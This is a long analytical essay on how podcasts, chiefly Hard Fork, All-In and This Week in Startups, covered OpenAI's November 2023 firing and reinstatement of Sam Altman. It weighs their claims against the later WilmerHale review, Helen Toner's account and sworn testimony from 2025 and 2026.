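# How podcasts covered OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

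## The firing, the reinstatement and what later came out about the reasons

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, the board agreed to take him back. The directors gave one reason for the firing, without examples, and said almost nothing more in public that week. Many people therefore got their explanation from podcasts, whose hosts recorded within hours or days and often knew little more than their listeners.

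Much better evidence exists now. A law firm reviewed the firing, and two of the directors who voted for it have described their reasons. In 2025 and 2026, several people involved also testified under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, one of its founders. The evidence has gaps, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the answer, but it is enough to judge the podcasts by.

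### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 its founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They set one up in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023.

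The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI when the board fired Altman. In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all the organisation's activities, and said that most of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, the other investors or the staff, but they could not make any of them stay afterwards.

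Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

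Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to do the most good. Part of the movement works on catastrophic risks from AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the movement's work, and McCauley had sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable role in the movement. Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed the votes of Sutskever, Altman's co-founder, and D'Angelo, the head of Quora.

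Several directors left OpenAI's board during 2023. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025, in which he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures created that majority.

### Five days in November

The board's statement on Friday said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors in their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair but was supposed to remain as president. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that he quit the same afternoon. By evening, SiliconANGLE's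 *AI coup* (2023) was reporting three more resignations, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, so his memo is evidence only of what the board had told the executives. Reporters had the memo the same day, and anyone recording a podcast on Sunday could have read it.

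Sutskever's testimony gave more detail on two other exchanges from that weekend. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. He also described a proposal, on Saturday or Sunday, for the rival AI company Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the merger than he was, and recalled Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

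Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down, which made his appointment look like a clue to the board's motives. But within hours of taking the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

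By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounted. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Many probably signed out of loyalty and fear for the company. Some may also have had a financial motive, since staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale went ahead after Altman's return. Sutskever also signed the letter, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

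Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat at first. The agreement also provided for an independent investigation.

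### The WilmerHale review, March 2024

The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The summary is OpenAI's own account of its lawyers' conclusions, and the board had a strong interest in settling the matter.

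According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because of a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" on its side, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances", or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. The firm also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November had accurately given its reasons. It faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

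The findings on Altman himself are less clear. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings would fit if Altman had misled his directors in ways that another board would have forgiven, or if the directors had misjudged him. OpenAI's summary supports the view that the directors honestly stopped trusting him, but it leaves open whether they were right to and never states whether he had been less than candid. Taylor went no further when he talked to reporters that day. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quoted him on a "significant breakdown in trust" between the old board and both Altman and Brockman.

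Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusions. At the time, OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that WilmerHale had submitted a report and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. But in April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the inquiry never produced a written report. If so, there is no fuller document to release, and OpenAI's few paragraphs are the main public record of what the lawyers concluded.

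Weaker complaints about the review also circulated. A forum comment under the title *An OA update* repeated hearsay that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality and looked only at the firing. The second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale had examined additional issues it came across. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, and that he had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

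### Helen Toner's account, May 2024

On 28 May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner gave the most detailed public explanation of the firing that any of the four directors had yet offered. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening inside the company and in some cases lied outright. She was not speaking under oath, and she had voted to fire Altman and lost her board seat as a result.

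She gave examples. The board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund carrying the company's name, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. On several occasions he had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes that the company had, so that the directors could hardly tell whether those processes worked. (Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who had tested GPT-4 before its release, had separately taken his own worries about safety to a director.)

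Toner's last example concerned a research paper she and two colleagues had published in October 2023 on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. One passage contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had pushed competitors to hurry, with Anthropic's choice to hold back its own chatbot. Altman complained to her that criticism from a director would damage the company. According to Toner, he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

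Sutskever later testified that he remembered the article mainly for praising Anthropic, and that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish it. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had, at least at one point, expressed support for the idea. So Altman did not invent the wish to see her leave. But even if the disagreement about her paper was real, he could still have misrepresented some directors' views to others, as Toner alleged.

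A few days before the podcast, Toner and McCauley had written in *The Economist* that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately complained to the board of a toxic culture of lying under Altman. Taylor, replying for OpenAI, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He repeated WilmerHale's finding that safety, the pace of development and finances were not the reasons for Altman's firing. Toner had made a somewhat different claim, that Altman deceived the board, sometimes about safety, and Taylor did not address her examples individually.

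Two of those examples have since gained some support. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out and now works for a Musk company, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without telling it. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the board's wish to remove him was related to how little it knew about his personal investments. The letter is weak support for the example about Altman's money, since it only cites a newspaper report.

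### Sutskever's memo

Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever on 1 October 2025. Most of what people outside OpenAI know about the directors' case against Altman in autumn 2023 comes from his testimony.

Sutskever had talked to the three independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo and sent it to all three as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He did not send Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The same fear would explain the haste and secrecy that WilmerHale criticised. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

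Sutskever's memo looked much weaker after OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had written that Altman lost his previous job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him. One episode he had listed as lying was Altman telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which some would call bad management.

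He conceded that the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and said he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in such cases. But when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He still owned a stake in OpenAI at the time and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, those interests would have given him reason to concede more than he did.

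The memo is mostly about what Altman told his executives. The directors' own testimony is better evidence of whether he also lied to the board.

### Testimony at the trial, spring 2026

Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty. The witnesses testified under oath, some in recorded depositions, but each side had every reason to pick out the passages that suited it.

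Murati's testimony matters most, because she had supplied much of Sutskever's material but wanted Altman to remain chief executive. *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, a Reuters account carried by The Standard, reports her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had undermined her in her job and had at times deceived her. But she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and she said that after the firing "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She evidently thought both that Altman was untruthful and that the company might not survive his removal, which many of the podcasts would treat as rival positions.

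Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati also said Altman was not telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. This is almost certainly an incident in Sutskever's memo, which has a section on Altman lying to Murati about what the company lawyer Jason Kwon thought of the "DSB", the deployment safety board. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted that he knew of the matter only secondhand and could not say whether the model was eventually reviewed, whereas Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman. The memo went to the three independent directors, so they had the allegation before they voted.

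The two former directors testified by video. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries senior staff had brought to the board. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people for their *New Yorker* investigation, had come to a similar view a few weeks earlier. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes, from a trivial boast about table tennis to alleged deceptions of directors and executives about safety testing.

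Sutskever testified on 11 May and confirmed the memo. He said he had signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. His reversal is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty, although a number of listeners in 2023 took it that way. Altman testified the next day and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked again whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to DW.

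No court has decided who was right about any of this. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. His claims were for breach of charitable trust, aiding that breach and unjust enrichment, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI's side. The jury did not reach the merits of these claims, and nobody had asked it to rule on whether the board was justified in firing Altman.

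### Safety and candour

Nearly all the evidence suggests that the board fired Altman because it could no longer believe what he told it. This evidence comes from sources that otherwise disagree: the board's statement, Lightcap, Shear, WilmerHale, Toner and McCauley. In November 2023, however, the most popular theory was that the board had fired him for developing or releasing AI too fast.

The safety and honesty explanations for the firing are easy to confuse because some of Altman's alleged untruths were about safety. If the directors had fired him for openly planning to release GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the dispute would have been over safety policy. But if he had falsely told them that the lawyers had approved skipping the review, even a director who was content with the release could have concluded that the board had lost its means of supervising him. This was serious under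 OpenAI's structure because the directors existed to hold the company to its mission and depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew. Sutskever himself linked Altman's conduct to safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to safe AGI", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

WilmerHale's finding that "product safety" was not the cause is compatible with Toner's complaint that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. A podcast host who said the firing was about safety could have meant that product safety was the cause or that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. The evidence supports the second claim much better than the first.

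## Hard Fork: two reporters covering the story as it broke

Hard Fork is a weekly *New York Times* technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose, a columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who founded and edits the technology newsletter Platformer. They released three episodes about the board crisis in five days. In the first they doubted that a disagreement over safety could explain the firing, and in the second they reported that safety was at least part of the reason. Later information fits the first episode better, although the hosts knew less when they recorded it.

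The hosts had unusually good access to Altman, though his firing still stunned Newton. In his 20 November Platformer column, *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Newton described running into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference. Altman suggested a conversation about the long-term future of AI. The hosts recorded it on 15 November, two days before the firing, and asked him about copyright, open-source models, responsible development and worst-case scenarios.

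Newton had also questioned Toner on stage at the Code Conference less than two months earlier. He asked whether she would use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. By his own account, he worded the question badly, as if she could close the whole company, and she demurred. When he emailed her after the firing, she declined to comment. Altman's side, meanwhile, was posting constantly on X. Newton blamed the directors for letting Altman become the hero of the story, because they stayed silent while he and his allies coordinated their posts.

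### Friday 17 November: a guess about money

The hosts recorded an emergency episode on the evening of the firing and released it the next day. They stressed how little they knew, and they hedged when they mentioned the theory that effective altruists on the board had led a coup. They doubted that a disagreement over safety could explain such an abrupt firing. Their leading guess was that Altman had some financial entanglement the board objected to.

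The guess about money was partly right. By Monday, Newton had listed several of Altman's outside ventures in Platformer: Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs; a new venture fund; and a proposed company to make AI chips, for which Altman was seeking billions of dollars. The chip company troubled Newton most, because OpenAI's nonprofit existed to promote cautious development and Altman was trying to build a business that might speed development up. Newton also asked what Altman had told the board about these projects, and when.

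That last question looks best in hindsight, because Toner later complained about the OpenAI Startup Fund and the *Wall Street Journal* reported how little the board knew about Altman's investments. The early denials did not rule out such a motive. Lightcap's memo excluded "our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices", which most naturally refers to the company's practices, and WilmerHale's finding concerned OpenAI's finances, so neither covers what Altman disclosed about his own. Still, nobody who voted for the firing has presented money as the main reason, and Toner describes the fund as one example of a wider habit.

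The theory of an EA-led coup has held up less well, and the hosts were right to hedge it. Sutskever wrote the memo against Altman, and the evidence does not show that Toner and McCauley led the other directors, though they may well have argued hard for the firing.

The hosts reasonably doubted that a dispute over safety caused the firing, but its speed was a poor reason for that doubt. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the directors probably rushed at the end because they feared Altman would find out. They might have acted just as fast over a long-running dispute about safety.

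### Monday 20 November: safety returns

By the second episode, Shear had replaced Murati, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The hosts now reported that the firing was at least partly about safety, though Lightcap and Shear had denied it. They also said they should have explained the board's mission earlier. The second half of the episode was the interview with Altman from the previous Wednesday.

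Newton's column of the same day described the evidence then circulating for a safety motive. Sutskever had told an all-hands meeting that removing Altman was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and some employees took this to mean that the company was moving too fast. OpenAI had also released GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, at its developer conference. Newton called them a first step towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with less supervision, and noted that the release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. *The Atlantic* had also reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT largely because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot.

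All of this was reasonable to report, but it supports less than it seemed to. In his later testimony, Sutskever treated Altman's conduct itself as a danger to safety. He could have meant the same thing in his 2023 remark to the staff, which sounds like a complaint about speed. The release of GPTs cannot have started the conflict, because it came less than two weeks before the firing, when Sutskever's doubts were already at least a year old.

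The hosts' report was therefore right only in that some of Altman's alleged untruths concerned safety procedures. Anyone who heard "partly about safety" that Monday would probably have pictured a board trying to slow down a product, and there is little evidence that it was doing so. Shear denied only a "specific disagreement on safety", which doesn't rule out that the board had stopped believing what Altman told it about safety.

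Their regret about the board's mission was justified, because a listener who didn't know the mission could hardly make sense of directors who seemed willing to wreck a company worth as much as $90 billion. Newton spent much of his column on the missing background. OpenAI's founders had considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up before settling on a nonprofit, because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. The nonprofit then found that even $1 billion would not go far in training large models, and took on private investors. Newton argued that questions about worst cases, which can be extremely annoying in a for-profit company, can feel like the only ones worth asking in a nonprofit like OpenAI.

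He was also more generous to effective altruism than most commentators that week. He acknowledged the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, who had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But he pointed out that effective altruists had funded research on the long-term consequences of AI well before large language models were widely available, and said they had been right to expect rapid progress.

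Newton noticed in his column that the board had tilted away from business interests after Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left it in March 2023. That observation looks better now than it did then, because Sutskever had been waiting for such departures, although he cared about the directors' loyalties and Newton cared about the balance between corporate and public-benefit interests.

The hosts objected to treating the dispute as "Team Sam versus Team Safety", which was probably their best judgment of the week. Neither Murati nor Sutskever fits either team. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay, and Sutskever voted to fire him, then signed the letter demanding his return.

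They were wrong to expect that a single inciting incident would emerge. This was a natural expectation, since boards seldom dismiss a successful chief executive overnight without a scandal, but Toner has since testified that there was no one cause. The nearest thing to an incident is the row over her research paper, and Fortune (2024) wrote that matters came to a head after it. But Toner described it as "another example" of behaviour that had already damaged the directors' trust, when they were already discussing Altman. The expectation also hurt the board, because a listener waiting for a scandal would have taken each day without one as evidence that the directors had no case, when their case may have been hard to summarise in a sentence.

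The hosts also said the tender offer was doomed, but it went ahead once Altman was back. Newton made a similar mistake in his column, where he found it extremely difficult to imagine how OpenAI could raise the money it needed. Both forecasts assumed the damage was permanent, as most people would have on Monday afternoon, when Altman was apparently on his way to Microsoft.

### Wednesday 22 November: "the capitalists have won"

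The third episode came out after the agreement on Altman's return. The hosts criticised the directors for never giving an example of what Altman had done, discussed Toner's paper, and said that "the capitalists have won". They concluded that the board had to go but that its concerns deserved attention.

Newton had taken a similar position in Platformer on Monday. He wrote that the board had "overplayed its hand" and failed entirely as a steward of the institution, but had been right to worry about who builds powerful AI and on what terms. He went further and said the board could never have won a fight with Altman, even if it had explained itself well.

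It is hard to say whether a better-prepared board would have prevailed, and WilmerHale's criticism of the board's haste does not settle the question. Murati already believed that Altman had deceived her, so she was perhaps the executive the directors were most likely to persuade. With her support and examples to show the staff, they might have kept some of the company on their side. But the employees also had money at stake and a standing offer of jobs at Microsoft, and examples would have changed neither.

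The criticism about examples is much stronger. Some of the directors' material would have exposed Murati or other staff, and Sutskever knew much of it only secondhand. But the directors could have said that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter without betraying any source.

"The capitalists have won" fairly described who had shown more power that week, but it was too early to say whether it also described how OpenAI would be run. Roose and Newton soon had a chance to develop the claim.

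### The conversation with Ezra Klein

Ezra Klein, Roose's colleague at the *Times*, invited both hosts onto The Ezra Klein Show for *A Lot Has Happened in A.I. Let's Catch Up* (2023), released on 1 December. New Savanna's blog post *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) reproduces part of the discussion. Klein said that safety was clearly not behind the dispute between Altman and the board. Both sides had told him this. He had refused for some time to believe it, because a disagreement about safety seemed so fundamental, but had finally been convinced.

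Klein introduced the point as something he agreed with, which suggests that one of his guests had just made it. In the reply the blog reproduces, neither Roose nor Newton objected or defended their report of 20 November that safety had played a part. Within eleven days, the three journalists seem to have reached roughly the position WilmerHale took in March 2024. Klein's version was slightly too simple, since it ignored the possibility that Altman had misinformed the board about safety. But his sources on the board's side had evidently told him privately much the same thing Lightcap and Shear had told everyone else.

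Klein was more interested in what the crisis had revealed about OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit board was supposed to be able to fire Altman or even shut the company down. When it tried to fire him, on grounds Klein did not think very strong, it could not, because the company could reassemble itself at Microsoft. He acknowledged the argument that the new directors might stand up to Altman better, but he doubted that they shared Toner and McCauley's views on AI safety and expected them to care a great deal about whether OpenAI made money.

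Roose agreed, and attributed it to the odd character of the companies' founders, who were both excited by AGI and terrified of it. They therefore built in safeguards that an ordinary start-up would never have considered. He thought such structures were now giving way to shareholders, because companies that need that much money to train models have to make concessions to the people who provide it. He predicted that OpenAI would come to look much more like a traditional technology company.

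That prediction was mostly right. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in which investors hold ordinary shares. But the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so the capitalists' victory is less complete on paper than the hosts had suggested. In practice, this matters only if a future board could use that power without losing the staff, and nothing since 2023 has tested whether it could.

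Newton called the outcome sad. He thought the companies' unusual structures had helped them recruit idealistic people who took the dangers of AI seriously. He wanted such people on boards, and thought they had lost a great deal of influence in two weeks.

### Second thoughts, 2024 to 2026

The hosts returned to the firing in Hard Fork's *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (2024), released on 31 May, three days after Toner gave her account on another podcast. Roose went through her examples. Newton discussed the release of ChatGPT and made an argument that the news coverage had mostly missed. He said the directors of a normal start-up would have been delighted to discover that their chief executive had launched a hit without their knowledge, but OpenAI's directors were there to manage such releases carefully. He concluded that Altman did not see himself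 as working for a nonprofit in the traditional sense.

The first half of this is persuasive and explains why an omission that sounds trivial could matter to this particular board. Zilis's later testimony about the board's alarm supports it. The conclusion about Altman's state of mind is speculation. He might have kept quiet to avoid the board's scrutiny, or because he did not expect much to come of the release, and Toner's account does not indicate which.

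Newton was also exasperated with Toner. "Why the heck could Helen Toner not have told us this in November?" he asked. He recognised that the directors had feared legal retaliation, but said that Americans have an absolute right to tell the truth. That is too simple, because truth is a defence against defamation but doesn't stop a rich company from suing, and directors usually owe their organisation some confidentiality. Newton did not think speaking up would have changed the result, which is consistent with his November 2023 column, but he thought it would have spared the AI safety movement months of ridicule, in which its members looked like "a bunch of nerds" afraid of a ghost in the machine.

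The two hosts were harder on OpenAI's response than they had been on the company in 2023. Newton called Taylor's statement of disappointment in Toner "insane". Roose said that a new safety committee with Altman on it would not reassure anyone who already distrusted him. But Roose quoted only Taylor's complaint that Toner kept returning to the subject, and left out Taylor's reference to the WilmerHale review. Even a sceptic about the review should have wanted it mentioned, because listeners would not have learned from the segment that a law firm had looked into the firing and found that safety was not the cause.

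They also disagreed about how much lasting damage the board had done to its own cause. Newton had predicted in November 2023 that it would be a long time before anyone else in the industry tried anything but the path of least resistance. In May 2024 he credited safety advocates with persuading governments to act, but felt less safe about OpenAI itself, which had just disbanded its team working on how to control future, more powerful systems. Roose was more hopeful, citing new government bodies and the voluntary commitments 16 AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He thought AI safety had become a concern for ordinary people.

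Nearly a year later, Hard Fork's *Tech Stock Shock + Solving the Mystery of OpenAI's "Blip"* promised to "finally solve the mystery" of the firing. The guest, Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had written a book about Altman, attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust and poor communication. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of an interview she gave to a different podcast, adds a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board and specific occasions when the directors felt misled. Her explanation was slower and less dramatic than the single inciting incident the Hard Fork hosts had expected in 2023.

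Altman returned to the show in 2025 for a live recording, his first appearance since the week of the firing. Newton recalled in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that Altman had asked backstage for only interesting questions and warned him, "I don't strike first. But I do strike back."

On 10 April 2026 the hosts interviewed Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about their *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. StationLM's *Anthropic's Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), a summary and transcript of the episode, quotes Farrow as saying that an extraordinary number of people come away from working with Altman alleging that he "lies repeatedly about things big and small". When former directors criticised Altman's honesty a month later at the trial, regular Hard Fork listeners had been hearing such criticisms for two years. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI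 Trial* (2026) also remarked that they were not new.

By the April 2026 episode, the hosts had conflicts of interest to disclose. Roose said that the *Times* was suing OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity over alleged copyright violations, and Newton said that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Newton has also said that he is an independent contractor and does not speak for the *Times*. The Anthropic connection matters for the interview with Farrow and Marantz because their investigation drew on people like Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei had compiled his own memos about Altman's behaviour.

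Both interests would tend to favour a harsh view of Altman, and the hosts did become harsher. But the lawsuit cannot have influenced the three episodes of November 2023, since the *Times* filed it only at the end of December. The hosts' tone also changed after new evidence emerged, first from Toner and then from reporters at other publications. Unequal access to sources is more likely to have distorted the first three episodes, if anything did, because the hosts had an hour with Altman on tape and no comment from Toner.

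## All-In and This Week in Startups: the investors' view

The investors who host All-In and This Week in Startups treated the board crisis mainly as a question of incentives, asking who stood to lose money and who could threaten whom. They were good at predicting who would win but much worse at explaining why the board had acted.

All-In is a weekly talk show about technology, markets and politics. Its moderator, Jason Calacanis, was an early investor in Uber and also hosts This Week in Startups. His co-hosts are Chamath Palihapitiya, who was an executive at Facebook before he became a venture capitalist; David Sacks, who was PayPal's chief operating officer and later co-founded the firm Craft Ventures; and David Friedberg, who founded and sold a farm-data company. The others usually ask Friedberg to explain the science.

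The hosts knew several of the people involved. Calacanis told listeners on the night of the firing that he knew Altman socially, and that both had scouted start-ups for the venture firm Sequoia. Palihapitiya had worked at Facebook with D'Angelo and Taylor, two of the three directors on OpenAI's new board. Sacks had been at PayPal with Musk, and he and Calacanis helped Musk during the 2022 takeover of Twitter. These friendships gave the hosts reasons to favor different sides, so they probably mattered less than the hosts' profession. The hosts argued that boards work better when investors sit on them, and investors benefit if people believe that.

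### This Week in Startups, 17 and 20 November

Calacanis went live on the evening of the firing with Sunny Madra, an AI entrepreneur and regular guest, and released the recording the next day as This Week in Startups' *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023). Nearly 8,000 people were listening live on YouTube and X, and some asked questions. Calacanis refused to speculate about Altman's personal conduct. Instead, he and Madra suggested things Altman might have kept from the board: the data used to train the models, a security breach, the ownership of the company, or his many deals.

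Calacanis favoured the deals. He quoted a Silicon Valley saying, "no conflict, no interest", and said OpenAI had given early access to start-ups from Y Combinator, which Altman used to run. Altman had also backed Humane, a maker of wearable AI devices, while reportedly discussing a device of his own with the designer Jony Ive. Madra was more forgiving, and thought conflicts might have arisen faster than Altman could disclose them.

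Both men were puzzled that Altman had told Congress he owned no shares in OpenAI. Calacanis suggested that a fund or foundation under Altman's control might own some, which would make the statement technically true. Madra objected that the company's lawyers would know every shareholder and would have corrected him. Toner later made a related complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, although that fund invested in other companies, not in OpenAI.

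Calacanis gave 70% odds to a conflict of interest, 20% to a covered-up security breach and 10% to something else. Then the journalist Kara Swisher posted that her sources blamed the speed of development and a clash between OpenAI's profit-making and nonprofit sides. Calacanis changed his odds to 50% for the company's structure and 30% for conflicts of interest, and Madra put 90% on the structure. They had noticed earlier that the board's word "consistently" implied more than one incident, but neither gave odds for a chief executive who misled the board about several unrelated things.

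Calacanis also guessed that Sutskever had sided with Altman, though Sutskever had written the case against him. He thought losing Altman would do OpenAI little harm in the short or medium term because Altman had already made the important deals, but by Monday nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. He said of the reasons for the firing that within 72 hours "I guarantee you will have all the details," but they took more than two years to come out.

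Madra's comparison with Uber was more useful. He recalled that the struggle over Uber's chief executive lasted nearly a year and involved outside lawyers and firms. WilmerHale later criticised OpenAI's directors for skipping that kind of process.

Sacks joined them for This Week in Startups' *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), dated 20 November. The show's summary compares the destruction of value with the firing of Steve Jobs and the Theranos scandal, and blames the board for an abrupt and opaque dismissal. It adds that some employees held visas tied to OpenAI and might have been unable to leave, a point most accounts of the staff revolt left out. The threat of a mass departure was therefore probably weaker than 700 signatures suggested, though Microsoft's offer of jobs still made it credible.

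The episode also treated Altman's lack of equity as a flaw. This criticism has some merit, since a chief executive who cannot profit from the company has more reason to look for profit elsewhere. But shares would not have made Altman more candid with his directors, and they would have given him a personal reason to resist if the board ever wanted to hold back a profitable product.

Other business shows covered the story just as breathlessly. My First Million's *Sam Altman FIRED* (2023), an emergency episode released on 21 November, divided the events into acts and ended with predictions.

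### All-In's explanation: Q*

All-In had been off the air for a week when its hosts recorded episode 155 on 30 November, after OpenAI had formally announced Altman's return. They spent most of the episode interviewing the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and discussed OpenAI in the last 26 minutes. Sacks wondered aloud whether the story was stale.

In *All-In Podcast E155*, Sacks said the best theory of the firing came from Reuters, which had reported that staff researchers wrote to the board shortly beforehand about a breakthrough called Q*. He said ordinary language models were poor at mathematics because they predict the next word, whereas Q* could reportedly solve grade-school problems reliably and might improve with more computing power. He considered this a major step towards AGI because mathematics underlies physics, chemistry and encryption. He connected it with Altman's attempt to raise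 billions of dollars in the Middle East for a chip company, and concluded that Sutskever had probably panicked when the board was already worried about Altman's other activities.

Calacanis said this explained the events. When he asked Friedberg to explain the science, Friedberg said he didn't know enough.

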